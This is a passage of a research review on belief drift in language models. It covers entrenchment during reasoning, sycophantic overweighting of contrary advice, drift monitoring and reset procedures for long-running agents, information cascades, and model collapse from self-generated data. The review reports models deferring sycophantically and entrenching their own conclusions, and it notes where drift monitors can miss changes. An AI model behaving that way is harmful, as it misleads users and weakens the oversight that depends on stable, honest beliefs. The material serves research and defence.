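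| C | 0.50 | 0.49 | −0.01 |
| D | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| E | 0.90 | 0.94 | +0.04 |

The average starting belief is 0.50 and the average change is zero, so

$$M = \frac{(-0.4)(-0.05) + (-0.2)(0.02) + (0.4)(0.04)}{0.16 + 0.04 + 0 + 0.04 + 0.16} = \frac{0.032}{0.40} = 0.08.$$

With this slope, a belief of 0.90 tends to rise by about 0.03 and a belief of 0.10 tends to fall by the same amount. This pattern is belief entrenchment, but five questions are too few to establish it, because the slope's standard error is about 0.04. He et al. used more than 100 questions for each combination of model, prompt and method.

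He and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, with three prompts on three kinds of question. When the models reasoned step by step (*chain of thought*), 51 of the 54 scores were positive, and 48 of those were statistically significant. The average score was 0.037 for forecasting and 0.103 for contested opinions. For predicting whether a conference would accept a paper, they report an average of 0.086, but this ignores the signs of the scores. With the signs included, the average is 0.057.

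These scores are per reasoning step, so the effect can accumulate. If each step pushed beliefs away from 0.50 at a constant rate, ten steps would move a belief of 0.60 to about 0.64 at the forecasting rate and to about 0.76 at the rate for contested opinions.

The three negative scores all come from paper acceptance with a prompt telling the model to argue only for its existing belief, which is odd because that prompt ought to produce the most entrenchment. Asking for critical thinking made little difference overall, with an average score of 0.072 compared with 0.075 for no prompt.

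In a second method, two copies of a model debated each other. The results were weaker, with 41 of 54 scores positive and only 15 statistically significant.

| Average score, with signs | Step-by-step reasoning | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.037 | −0.010 |
| Contested opinions | 0.102 | 0.072 |
| Paper acceptance | 0.057 | 0.143 |

He and colleagues conclude that debate reduces entrenchment. Their figures support this for forecasting and, less clearly, for contested opinions, but debate did worse on paper acceptance.

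Entrenchment went with less accurate forecasts. For step-by-step forecasting, the fitted line puts the Brier score slightly below 0.25 (the score for always saying 50%) when the Martingale Score is zero. At a Martingale Score of 0.04, which is mild entrenchment, the line is above 0.25, so the forecasts are less accurate than always saying 50%. The link remained after He and colleagues controlled for model, prompt, method and kind of question. They didn't find it when they looked only at forecasts of paper acceptance, which they attribute to inconsistent conference decisions.

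DeepSeek R1, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, showed the least entrenchment. Most current models are also trained this way, but He and colleagues didn't study this kind of training systematically, so their averages for entrenchment may be too high for newer models.

### Whose belief does the score measure?

Random error in measuring the starting beliefs would make the Martingale Score too low. If a measurement of $b_0$ is too high, the change from it will look too small, which biases the slope downward. Suppose true beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.25 across questions and each measurement has an independent error of 0.05. An agent with no entrenchment would then score about −0.04. Such errors can hide entrenchment, so they don't explain the positive scores.

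The use of a judge is a more serious problem. Instead of asking the models for their beliefs, He and colleagues had GPT-4o read each chain of reasoning and fill in a probability after every step. They instructed it to give its own assessment as an independent observer. A positive score could therefore mean that the model entrenched its belief, or that one-sided reasoning gradually persuaded GPT-4o. GPT-4o's own reaction might also explain the odd negative scores, since a judge could discount obviously one-sided reasoning.

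Other judges, including two people, gave probabilities that correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.72 to 0.88. The probabilities are therefore fairly reproducible, but all the judges read the same text, so their agreement doesn't show that the text reflected the model's own belief. Judges who largely agree on the level of a belief can also disagree about changes of a few points, and the score depends on those changes.

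Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that a model's stated confidence mostly reflects how ready it is to commit to an answer, while the probabilities it gives to the words of the answer track the evidence better. An auditor should record both measures where those probabilities are available.

The auditor should also record answers the model gives without reasoning first. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) studied drift from harmful extra training, which changes the weights. In one case, drift was 21 percentage points when the model answered immediately and 5 points after it had reasoned for 256 tokens. Drift within a session may behave differently, but a monitor that always lets the model reason first could miss most of a change.

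### Yielding to others while entrenching alone

Geng and colleagues found models that changed their positions easily, while He and colleagues found models that resisted changing theirs. Kumaran and colleagues produced both effects in one model, Gemma 3 12B. After Gemma chose a latitude, the researchers showed it advice attributed to another model, along with that model's stated accuracy. They had invented the adviser, so they could vary both the advice and the accuracy. In half of the conditions, they also showed Gemma its own first answer.

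Even when Gemma received no advice, seeing its own answer raised its confidence to 21 points above what the evidence justified. When the answer was hidden, its confidence was almost exactly right. Seeing the answer also made Gemma much less likely to change it after contrary advice. It switched in 39% of cases when the answer was visible and 85% when it was hidden.

In a task so easy that the model always got it right, the researchers replaced its answer with a wrong one. The model usually changed that answer, so it wasn't simply copying. It also stopped favouring the first answer when they told it that the answer came from another model. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found the same favouritism when models rated answers, as described earlier.

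Gemma also gave contrary advice too much weight. Suppose a model is 80% sure of its answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of 4 to 1 by 3/7, which lowers the belief to 63%, so the model should keep its answer. With the first answer hidden, contrary advice moved Gemma's belief 2.6 times as far as it should have on average. In the example, a shift that large would lower the belief to about 37%, and the model would switch answers. Supporting advice moved Gemma's belief by nearly the right amount.

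The clearest case of drift is a model changing its answer after worthless advice. On a question with two options, an adviser with 50% accuracy does no better than chance. When such an adviser disagreed with Gemma, and Gemma couldn't see its own earlier answer, it switched about half the time, even though it had been 77% sure of that answer. The larger Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them.

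Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may teach models to defer, a tendency known as *sycophancy*. But they point out that a sycophantic model should overweight agreement as well as criticism, and Gemma hardly overweighted agreement. Sycophancy also can't explain why a model is more likely to keep an answer when it gave that answer itself.

The two findings are consistent if the effect of context depends on who wrote it. When a model reasons alone, its context fills with its own conclusions, which make it more confident. It gives too much weight to contradiction when another model argues against it. An agent that works alone for hours is therefore more likely to become entrenched in its beliefs, while one that talks with an insistent user or reads hostile web pages is more likely to give them up too easily. This is an inference from short experiments, and nobody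 has yet measured both effects in the same long session.

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025), ten models took part in 60 debates and privately rated their chance of winning after each of three rounds. The two sides' ratings should add up to about 100%, since only one side can win, but both sides tended to expect victory. A model can apparently be too sure that its arguments are winning and still change its position when someone later asks for it.

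### Does drift level off?

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) found in *Drift No More?* that drift tends to level off during long conversations, though they measured how closely models kept to a goal, not what they believed. Three open-weight models played customers with fixed goals in simulated shopping and flight-booking conversations. At each turn, the researchers compared the model's probabilities for its next words with those of GPT-4.1, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The divergence stayed within a fairly narrow band and didn't rise steadily.

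Dongre and colleagues explain this with a force that pulls the model back. They fitted the line

$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + b\,D_t,$$

where $D_t$ is the divergence at turn $t$. If $b$ is negative, high values tend to fall and low ones to rise, and the change averages zero at $-a/b$. In a separate rewriting task, the slopes for three models without reminders were −0.96, −1.05 and −1.43.

These slopes are weak evidence for a pull. With $b = -1$ the equation becomes $D_{t+1} = a$ plus noise, so the next value doesn't depend on the current one. Independent random numbers around a fixed average would give the same slope. The flat paths are better evidence that drift levels off, but they cover only about ten turns.

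Other results suggest that whether beliefs level off depends on what the auditor measures. Kim and colleagues saw probabilities settle after a few answers. Geng and colleagues found that persuasion changed stated positions early, while actions kept changing over ten rounds. With conservative texts, stated positions kept shifting further as the reading grew from 5,000 to 80,000 tokens. A belief that has levelled off may also be far from where it started.

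### What reminders do

Dongre and colleagues also restated the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7, which lowered the average divergence by 6% to 12%. A judge's ratings of how well the models kept to the goal rose from 2.7–2.9 out of 5 to 3.3–3.4. In the rewriting task, where the reminders repeated the rules for the text, the estimated resting level fell for two models but rose slightly for Llama 3.1 70B, from 14.8 to 15.7.

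A reminder is therefore an easy way to keep an agent on its task, but it may not correct a belief. Reminding an agent of its earlier conclusion could make matters worse, since Gemma stuck to an answer much more strongly when the answer was visible. Restating the goal, the rules and the evidence without the conclusion is safer.

A model with consistent beliefs can still be poorly calibrated. Kim and colleagues trained a model so that its first answer matched the probabilities it would later settle on. This greatly reduced drift and, in most of their tests, improved calibration. But on one set of science questions, a version that started with one earlier answer had an expected calibration error of 0.19, compared with 0.13 for the untrained model asked in the usual way.

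### Benchmarks that track beliefs over many sessions

*BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) tests whether a model can follow a user's changing beliefs, using 2,400 simulated histories of 10 to 50 sessions each. It doesn't test whether the model's own beliefs hold steady, but one of its measures, the *Evidence Sensitivity Index*, would work for that too. In some sessions the user meets new evidence, and in others the conversation only creates pressure to change. The index is the share of evidence sessions in which the model records a change of belief, minus the share of pressure sessions in which it does. A model that records a change in 80% of evidence sessions and 20% of pressure sessions scores 0.6, while a model that always or never records a change scores 0.

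Claude 3.5 Sonnet with access to earlier sessions scored highest, at 0.63, and GPT-4o scored 0.42. Both models are now old. Access to earlier sessions made the models better at following real changes but hardly affected their scores for resisting drift. Those scores are hard to interpret because the formula compares the direction of the model's change with the direction of the user's true change, which should be zero in a session without evidence.

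### Monitoring an agent in use

A developer can apply the same ideas to an agent at work by comparing it with a fresh copy that has the same evidence.

1. Before the agent starts, write about ten probe questions and keep their wording fixed. Include beliefs the work depends on, a few questions with known answers, and a few that the work shouldn't affect. Ask for probabilities, and for some questions add a choice of action.
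2. Put each question several times to a new copy of the agent with no session behind it. This gives the starting belief and shows how much the answers vary by chance.
3. At intervals, copy the session and question the copy. The agent itself never sees the questions or its answers, so they can't harden its beliefs.
4. Give another new copy the evidence that the agent has collected, in shuffled order and without the agent's reasoning or anyone's attempts at persuasion. Ask it the same questions.
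5. Reset the agent if its answer to any question differs from the second copy's by more than a set amount on two checks in a row.

Suppose an agent's belief starts at 0.40 and is now 0.75, while a new copy of the model, given the same evidence, arrives at 0.55. The evidence then accounts for 0.15 of the change, and the other 0.20 is probably drift. This split is an estimate, because the new copy may also misread the evidence, and the framing of a long text could sway both copies. Having a separate model extract the findings from the sources first can reduce the risk from framing. Testing the new copy on questions with known answers helps show whether it is a reliable standard.

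The reset threshold should reflect the chance variation from the second step. If single answers have a standard deviation of 0.08, the difference between two averages of four answers has a standard error of about 0.06. A threshold of 0.15 would then give a false alarm on at least one of ten questions in about 8% of checks. Resetting only when the same question exceeds the threshold in two consecutive checks reduces this to less than 0.1%.

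After a reset, the agent should start again with its goal, the evidence and any finished work that someone has checked. A summary written by the old agent could carry the drift into the new session.

The main drawback is how much the model has to read. Ten questions with four answers each require 40 passes through the session. With a 100,000-token session and 30,000 tokens of evidence, one check involves about 5.2 million tokens, though storing the processed text for reuse greatly reduces the computation for repeated passes. Resets also lose useful reasoning that the agent never wrote down. For a short task with an answer that someone will check anyway, the drawbacks of monitoring would probably outweigh the benefits. Monitoring makes more sense for an agent that runs for days, or one whose early judgments determine actions that are hard to undo.

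## Learners that learn from each other or from their own output

Giving an agent's evidence to a fresh copy of the agent shows how far the agent has persuaded itself of a belief, but only if the evidence is independent of the agent, which it often isn't. A search may return articles that other models wrote, a colleague may repeat what the agent said, and a training set may contain an earlier model's answers. A learner that treats this repeated material as new evidence counts the same evidence twice.

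Suppose one analyst has evidence that favours a claim by 3 to 1 and tells a second analyst, who has separate evidence also worth 3 to 1. She multiplies the two and reports odds of 9 to 1. The first analyst treats her report as independent, multiplies it by his own 3 to 1, and gets 27 to 1. The right odds are still 9 to 1, because her report already includes his evidence. If he sends the 27 to 1 back and she makes the same mistake, she reaches 243 to 1, though neither has seen any new evidence since the first exchange.

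### Information cascades

A group can also stop learning even when everyone counts the evidence correctly. In an *information cascade*, people find it best to copy earlier choices regardless of their own information, so later people learn nothing from their choices. The idea goes back to two 1992 papers, one by Banerjee and the other *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch.

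*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) describes a simple model in which people decide one at a time whether to adopt a product that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person has a private signal that is right, say, 70% of the time, and sees earlier people's choices but not their signals. If their information for and against adopting is evenly balanced, they follow their own signal.

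The first person follows their own signal. The second does too, because a contrary signal would only balance the first person's. If both adopt, the third person can tell that both had favourable signals, and adopts even with an unfavourable one. The fourth person learns nothing from the third, who would have adopted with either signal, and so is in the same position, as is everyone after that. If the first two disagree, their choices cancel out and the third person is in the position the first was in.

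Each pair has a 49% chance of both being right, a 9% chance of both being wrong, and a 42% chance of disagreeing. The process ends only when a pair agrees, so the chance that everyone ends up making the wrong choice is

$$\frac{0.09}{0.09 + 0.49} \approx 0.16.$$

A cascade has a 99% chance of starting by the time ten people have chosen, and on average only 3.4 people act on their own signals. If people could see each other's signals, the majority of 99 signals would be wrong only about one time in 60,000.

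People who understand the cascade aren't overconfident. They put the odds in favour of the popular choice at 49 to 9, or about 5.4 to 1, however many others have made it. Someone who counted 20 adoptions as 20 independent signals would put the odds above 20 million to 1. *Beliefs and Social Networks* (Zollman, 2025) reports that people do make this mistake in experiments, because they don't realize that they should ignore choices made late in a cascade. Some also trust their own signals too much, which helps the people after them because their choices then reveal those signals.

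The 16% figure depends on how people break ties. In the original paper by Bikhchandani and colleagues, people toss a coin, which raises the chance of a wrong cascade to about 25%. The second person then sometimes copies the first despite a contrary signal, so two matching choices may rest on a single signal.

A cascade is also easy to break, because it rests on little evidence. Suppose two people have adopted a product and someone publishes a test result against it that is as reliable as one private signal. The next person with an unfavourable signal has evenly balanced information and rejects the product, so choices become informative again. With signals that are right 75% of the time, Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated an 81% chance of ending in the right cascade. An average of one public result per thousand people raised this to 86%, and ten per thousand raised it to 98%. But a weak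 public result before anyone has chosen can leave some people worse off, because it makes the first choices less informative.

Cascades depend on choices being too coarse to reveal what people know. If each person announced a probability instead of adopting or rejecting, later people could usually infer that person's signal. Likewise, language model agents working as a team should share their probabilities and evidence as well as their verdicts. A finer scale doesn't always help. In Banerjee's model, people can choose any number between 0 and 1, but they still copy each other because only the exactly right number earns a reward.

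### When sharing results makes a group less reliable

Sharing all the evidence prevents a cascade but doesn't guarantee that the group will find the truth. In the work of Banihashem and colleagues, customers who read every review still kept choosing the worse product because nobody tried the better one again. Nobody collected the evidence they needed, whereas in a cascade people have the evidence but keep it to themselves.

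In an example from Zollman (2007), *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, four medical researchers put the probability that a new treatment is better than the old one at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each works on the treatment they favour, and work on the old treatment reveals nothing about the new one. The new treatment is in fact better, but the two researchers testing it both get slightly discouraging results, each 1.5 times as probable if the new treatment is worse than if it is better.

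If all four see both results, even the most hopeful researcher's belief drops from 0.66 to 0.46. Nobody tests the new treatment again, so the group never discovers its mistake. If she had seen only her own result, her belief would have been about 0.56 and she would have run another test. Each discouraging result has a 40% chance, so the group loses the better treatment 16% of the time. The researchers count each result only once, so their greedy choices cause the failure, not double counting.

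In simulations, Zollman compared a *complete* network, in which every researcher sees everyone's results, with a *cycle*, in which each sees only those of two neighbours. The cycle was more likely to settle on the better treatment but took longer. When only one researcher in a group of six was still testing the new treatment, a densely connected group was almost three times as likely as a sparse one to stop testing it in the next round.

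*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) argues that this *Zollman effect* appears only when learning is very hard. The original simulations used success rates of 50% and 50.1%, with 1,000 trials per researcher per round. With so small a difference, a researcher's 1,000 trials of the better treatment make it look worse than the other about 46% of the time. If the better treatment succeeds 52.5% of the time, this drops to about 5%.

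Rosenstock and colleagues ran at least 10,000 simulations for each setting. With ten researchers and 1,000 trials per round, the cycle's advantage over the complete network was less than two percentage points at a success rate of 51% and zero at 52.5% and above. The advantage shrank in larger groups and grew when researchers ran fewer trials per round. With 100 researchers and the original success rates, the complete network found the better treatment in 99.12% of runs and the cycle in 100%, but the complete network took 20 rounds on average and the cycle 1,977.

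A similar pattern appears in a model by Kummerfeld and Zollman, where researchers follow an epsilon-greedy rule, usually choosing the option that looks best but sometimes exploring at random. The cycle, where each researcher shares results with two neighbors, did better when researchers explored 5% of the time. The complete network, where everyone shares with everyone, did better at 35%. Both differences shrank as the better option became easier to recognize. Researchers who keep testing on their own benefit from more information because a run of bad luck can't make them all stop.

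Despite these results, the effect may occur in real research, since nobody knows which settings describe a real group. Rosenstock and colleagues mention an experiment in which people in less connected groups did better on harder searches, as the models predict. Zollman now says there is no general answer to whether more connections help. *Robustness and Idealizations in Agent-Based Models of Scientific Interaction* changed several of the model's assumptions and also found that the effect of connections depends heavily on context.

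The more durable idea is *transient diversity*, that a group should test several options for a while before converging. Rosenstock and colleagues accept that good results require this in all the models they discuss. Sparse connections are one way to get it. Zollman (2009) showed that extreme starting beliefs can be another, because researchers who hold them are slow to change their minds and so keep testing both options. Combining extreme beliefs with limited information preserves too much diversity, and the group never settles on the truth.

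Connections can also reduce experimentation when people choose deliberately whether to experiment. In *The Impact of Connectivity on the Production and Diffusion of Knowledge* (2022), people who expect to see others' results leave the experiments to them, so a well-connected group spreads discoveries faster but makes fewer of them. Assigning a few members to explore directly addresses this lack of experimentation.

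### Models that label their own data

In *self-training*, a single model labels new examples and then trains on its own labels, so it copies itself. This takes little effort, but a label contains no information about the example beyond the model's existing beliefs.

Suppose a spam filter has ten correctly labelled emails that mention invoices, and six are spam by chance, though the true rate is 30%. The filter then labels 200 more invoice emails itself. The table shows the result if it records each one as "spam", its best guess, and if it records each one as 60% spam.

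| Labels the filter adds | Its estimate of the spam rate | New correct labels needed to bring this to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | About 5 |
| 200 labelled "60% spam" | 60% | About 105 |
| 200 labelled "spam" | 98% | About 505 |

Recording the uncertainty keeps the estimate from rising, but the filter still behaves as if it had seen 210 emails, so it is too confident in its estimate and slow to correct it. The common precaution of keeping only high-confidence labels won't remove these errors after the first round, because the filter now assigns them 98% confidence.

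Model-generated labels can also do harm before the main training starts. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data (2026)* studies whether labels from earlier models make systems discard important variables when they first select which ones to keep. A final model can't correct this mistake if it never receives the discarded variable.

Training a model on its own output works when something else checks that output. In reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, for example, the marks are new evidence. *SynthSentry (2026)* lists several methods that learn successfully from model-written data with the help of a verifier or known correct labels. The check has to be independent of the model's beliefs, because a model that marks its own answers gets no new evidence.

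### How recycled data lose rare cases

A model trained on samples from an earlier model can lose rare cases even if neither makes a systematic error. If a category makes up 1% of the data, the chance that it is missing from a sample of 100 is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37.$$

If a model learns only from a sample of the previous model's output, it gives zero probability to any category missing from that sample, so the category can't return without outside data. With 100 equally common categories and a sample of 100 outputs, about 37 categories would disappear in the first round.

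Repeated rounds wear down the rest. Measure diversity by the chance that two randomly chosen examples belong to different categories. If every model reproduces its training data perfectly and writes $n$ examples for the next, the average diversity after $t$ rounds is the starting diversity multiplied by

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)^{t}.$$

With 100 examples per round, it halves in 69 rounds. With a million, it takes about 700,000 rounds, so chance alone would hardly affect a model trained on a very large sample, except in its rarest cases.

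Real models have other errors too. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures (2026)* distinguishes errors from finite samples, from a model that can't represent the data exactly, and from imperfect training. The settings developers use to generate text can add another. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares every probability before rescaling, so in a choice between two options, a 1% probability falls to about 0.01% in one round.

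In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues reported that training repeatedly on model-written data led to *model collapse*. *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters (2025)* describes their result as models gradually forgetting the original data and eventually producing uniform and often meaningless output. The finding drew attention because developers collect training data from the web, where model-written text was spreading.

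The main reply, from Gerstgrasser and colleagues in the same year, was that collapse depends on throwing the old data away. If developers add each new batch to the original data instead of replacing it, a rare case in the original stays in the training set. In the simple example with batches of 100, each new batch also makes up a smaller share of the total. The fraction of the original diversity that remains after unlimited rounds is then, on average,

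$$\prod_{k=2}^{\infty}\left(1 - \frac{1}{100\,k^{2}}\right) \approx 0.994.$$

Keeping the data therefore almost eliminates the loss from chance but doesn't remove systematic errors. If each model almost never produces the rare category, 99 synthetic batches dilute it from 1% of the training set to 0.01%. According to *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, Barzilai and Shamir showed in 2025 that accumulating data prevents collapse only under certain conditions.

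Another remedy is to include a fixed share $\alpha$ of fresh real data in every round. Suppose each round adds an error of size $e$ and the synthetic data carry the old error forward. The total then settles at about

$$e + (1-\alpha)e + (1-\alpha)^2 e + \dots = \frac{e}{\alpha}.$$

This error is twice that of one round if half the data are real, and ten times if a tenth are real. With no real data, it grows without limit.

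Recent papers agree that real data help but disagree on how much is enough. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models (2026)* found that errors kept building up with 10% fresh data in one test of *diffusion models*, which generate data by gradually removing noise. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models (2026)* notes that earlier studies disagree about synthetic data. A small share of it did serious damage in some settings, while careful use of it helped in others. *Preventing Model Collapse (2026)*, from September, concludes that preventing collapse takes more human data than earlier work implied. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems (2026)*, from October, finds that real data also stabilize models that train on each other's output.

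These findings are compatible if the required share depends on how large each round's errors are and whether those errors are in the same direction. A developer can measure this by training a few generations of a small model and tracking its accuracy on rare cases. Average accuracy would be a poor guide, since getting every case wrong in a category that makes up 1% of the data lowers it by at most one percentage point.

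### The lock-in hypothesis

People can also be part of such a loop, because they learn from language models and developers train later models on what people write and prefer. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) proposes that this could lead whole populations to settle on false beliefs. It uses "lock-in" for a belief that becomes dominant and persists, even if evidence against it keeps arriving.

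In their mathematical model, $m$ people and one language model estimate an unknown quantity. Everyone keeps taking noisy measurements. The language model combines the beliefs that people report, giving each report a weight $\lambda_1$ relative to its own evidence, and people give the language model's answer a weight $\lambda_2$. Like the two analysts, both sides treat what they hear as independent, so they count old evidence again when it comes back to them.

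Evidence that goes from the people to the language model and back returns with its weight multiplied by $m\lambda_1\lambda_2$. If this product is below 1, the repeated evidence loses weight on each trip and everyone approaches the truth. If it is above 1, the repeated evidence gains weight and the group becomes certain of a wrong value. With $m = 100$ people and $\lambda_1 = \lambda_2 = 0.1$, the product is exactly 1. If both $\lambda$s are 0.2, it is 4, so after ten trips the earliest evidence counts about a million times over. New measurements arrive at a steady rate, so they can't outweigh it.

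A modest amount of trust is therefore enough to cause lock-in in a large group, though Qiu and colleagues point out that people usually give each member's view less weight as a group grows. Lock-in can also occur when a language model is personalized to one user. With $m = 1$, it requires $\lambda_1\lambda_2$ to exceed 1, which happens if the user and the model each trust the other's view more than their own evidence.

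The theorem counts any belief that isn't exactly right as wrong, so it is weaker than it may sound. If single measurements are typically off by 10, the average of 100 people's first measurements is typically off by only 1. A group that settled on a belief based on its early evidence could therefore be close to the truth. The danger is greater if the early measurements share an error or if the truth changes later, since the group would be too certain to respond.

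Qiu and colleagues tested whether something similar happens in ordinary language by simulating 100 people with GPT-4.1-Nano, a small model. Each held an opinion on a contested question from Reddit, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In every round, an "authority" played by the same model read all the opinions and announced a combined view, and the simulated people revised their opinions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the group's opinion ended near 0.1 or 0.9 on all four questions.

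The simulation shows that the loop can produce agreement on an extreme view, but it included no contrary evidence, so it doesn't show that a false belief would survive such evidence. The simulated people also all ran on the same model, so some of the convergence may reflect that model's biases. Repeating the simulation with an authority that ignored the group would show how much the loop contributes to the convergence.

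Qiu and colleagues then looked for signs of the loop in WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over a year. They measured the diversity of ideas in users' messages, mainly in those about morality, politics and religion. If new versions learn from people and repeat their beliefs back to them, diversity should fall over time, and its trend should turn downward whenever a new version arrives.

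On these topics, diversity fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The second prediction had more support, as the main measure took a significant downward turn at all three version changes. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures pointed to less diversity after new versions, but only two of these results were significant, and the result for the main measure was not ($p = 0.07$).

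This is weak evidence for the full loop. A new version might answer differently for reasons unrelated to what it learned from users, and people might respond by asking about different things. The evidence also covers only three dates, and people can discuss a narrower range of topics without believing anything false. Qiu and colleagues say they don't know why the drops occurred. They suggest experiments that randomly vary what a chatbot tells people, which could show whether its answers narrow people's views. Testing the full loop would also require training new models on what those people write afterward.

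### Comparing the remedies

The remedies differ in which copies they guard against, and none replaces a source of new evidence.

| Remedy | What it prevents | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the original data | Loss of rare cases when models train on model output | New output can dilute the original, which also goes out of date |
| Labels of origin | Counting one source several times | Much existing text has no reliable label |
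| Independent first judgements | Cascades | No protection against mistakes that everyone shares |
| Delayed sharing | Everyone dropping an option after the same bad luck | Good results spread slowly too |

Independent first judgements are usually the easiest remedy for a team of agents to use. If 25 people choose before seeing anyone else's choice, and their signals are right 70% of the time, the majority is wrong 1.7% of the time. If they choose in turn and a cascade forms, with people copying earlier choices, the majority is wrong 16% of the time. However, about 7.5 of the 25 independent choices will be wrong on average, compared with about 4.4 if people choose in turn, which matters if the choices have real consequences. The more reliable majority makes up for these extra mistakes once about 23 more people have followed it. Agents can avoid the extra mistakes by writing down a provisional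 answer, reading the others' answers, and only then acting.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent. Copies of one language model may make correlated errors, so adding different models or sources would help more than adding more copies.

Delayed sharing is harder to justify, because 100 researchers arranged in a cycle took about a hundred times as long to gain less than one percentage point of reliability. Rosenstock and colleagues recommend sharing all results and either requiring more data before anyone drops an option or keeping some researchers on the less popular option. Withholding results makes more sense when nobody can enforce such rules and the options are hard to tell apart.

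Labeling evidence with its origin addresses the cause of double counting. If the first analyst had known that the colleague's 9 to 1 included his own 3 to 1, he could have divided it out. In a team of agents, a developer can attach an identifier to each observation and have the agents combine observations instead of conclusions. If a summary drops the identifiers, the evidence in it can no longer be separated, so agents should keep the original observations as well.

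The labels are mostly missing on the open web. *SynthSentry* points out that existing remedies for collapse assume that a developer controls the training loop, knows which model produced the data, or has correct labels. Its method aims to detect model-written data without this information. Any detector will miss some of that data, so a developer who depends on rare cases should set aside data known to come from humans and check each new model against it.
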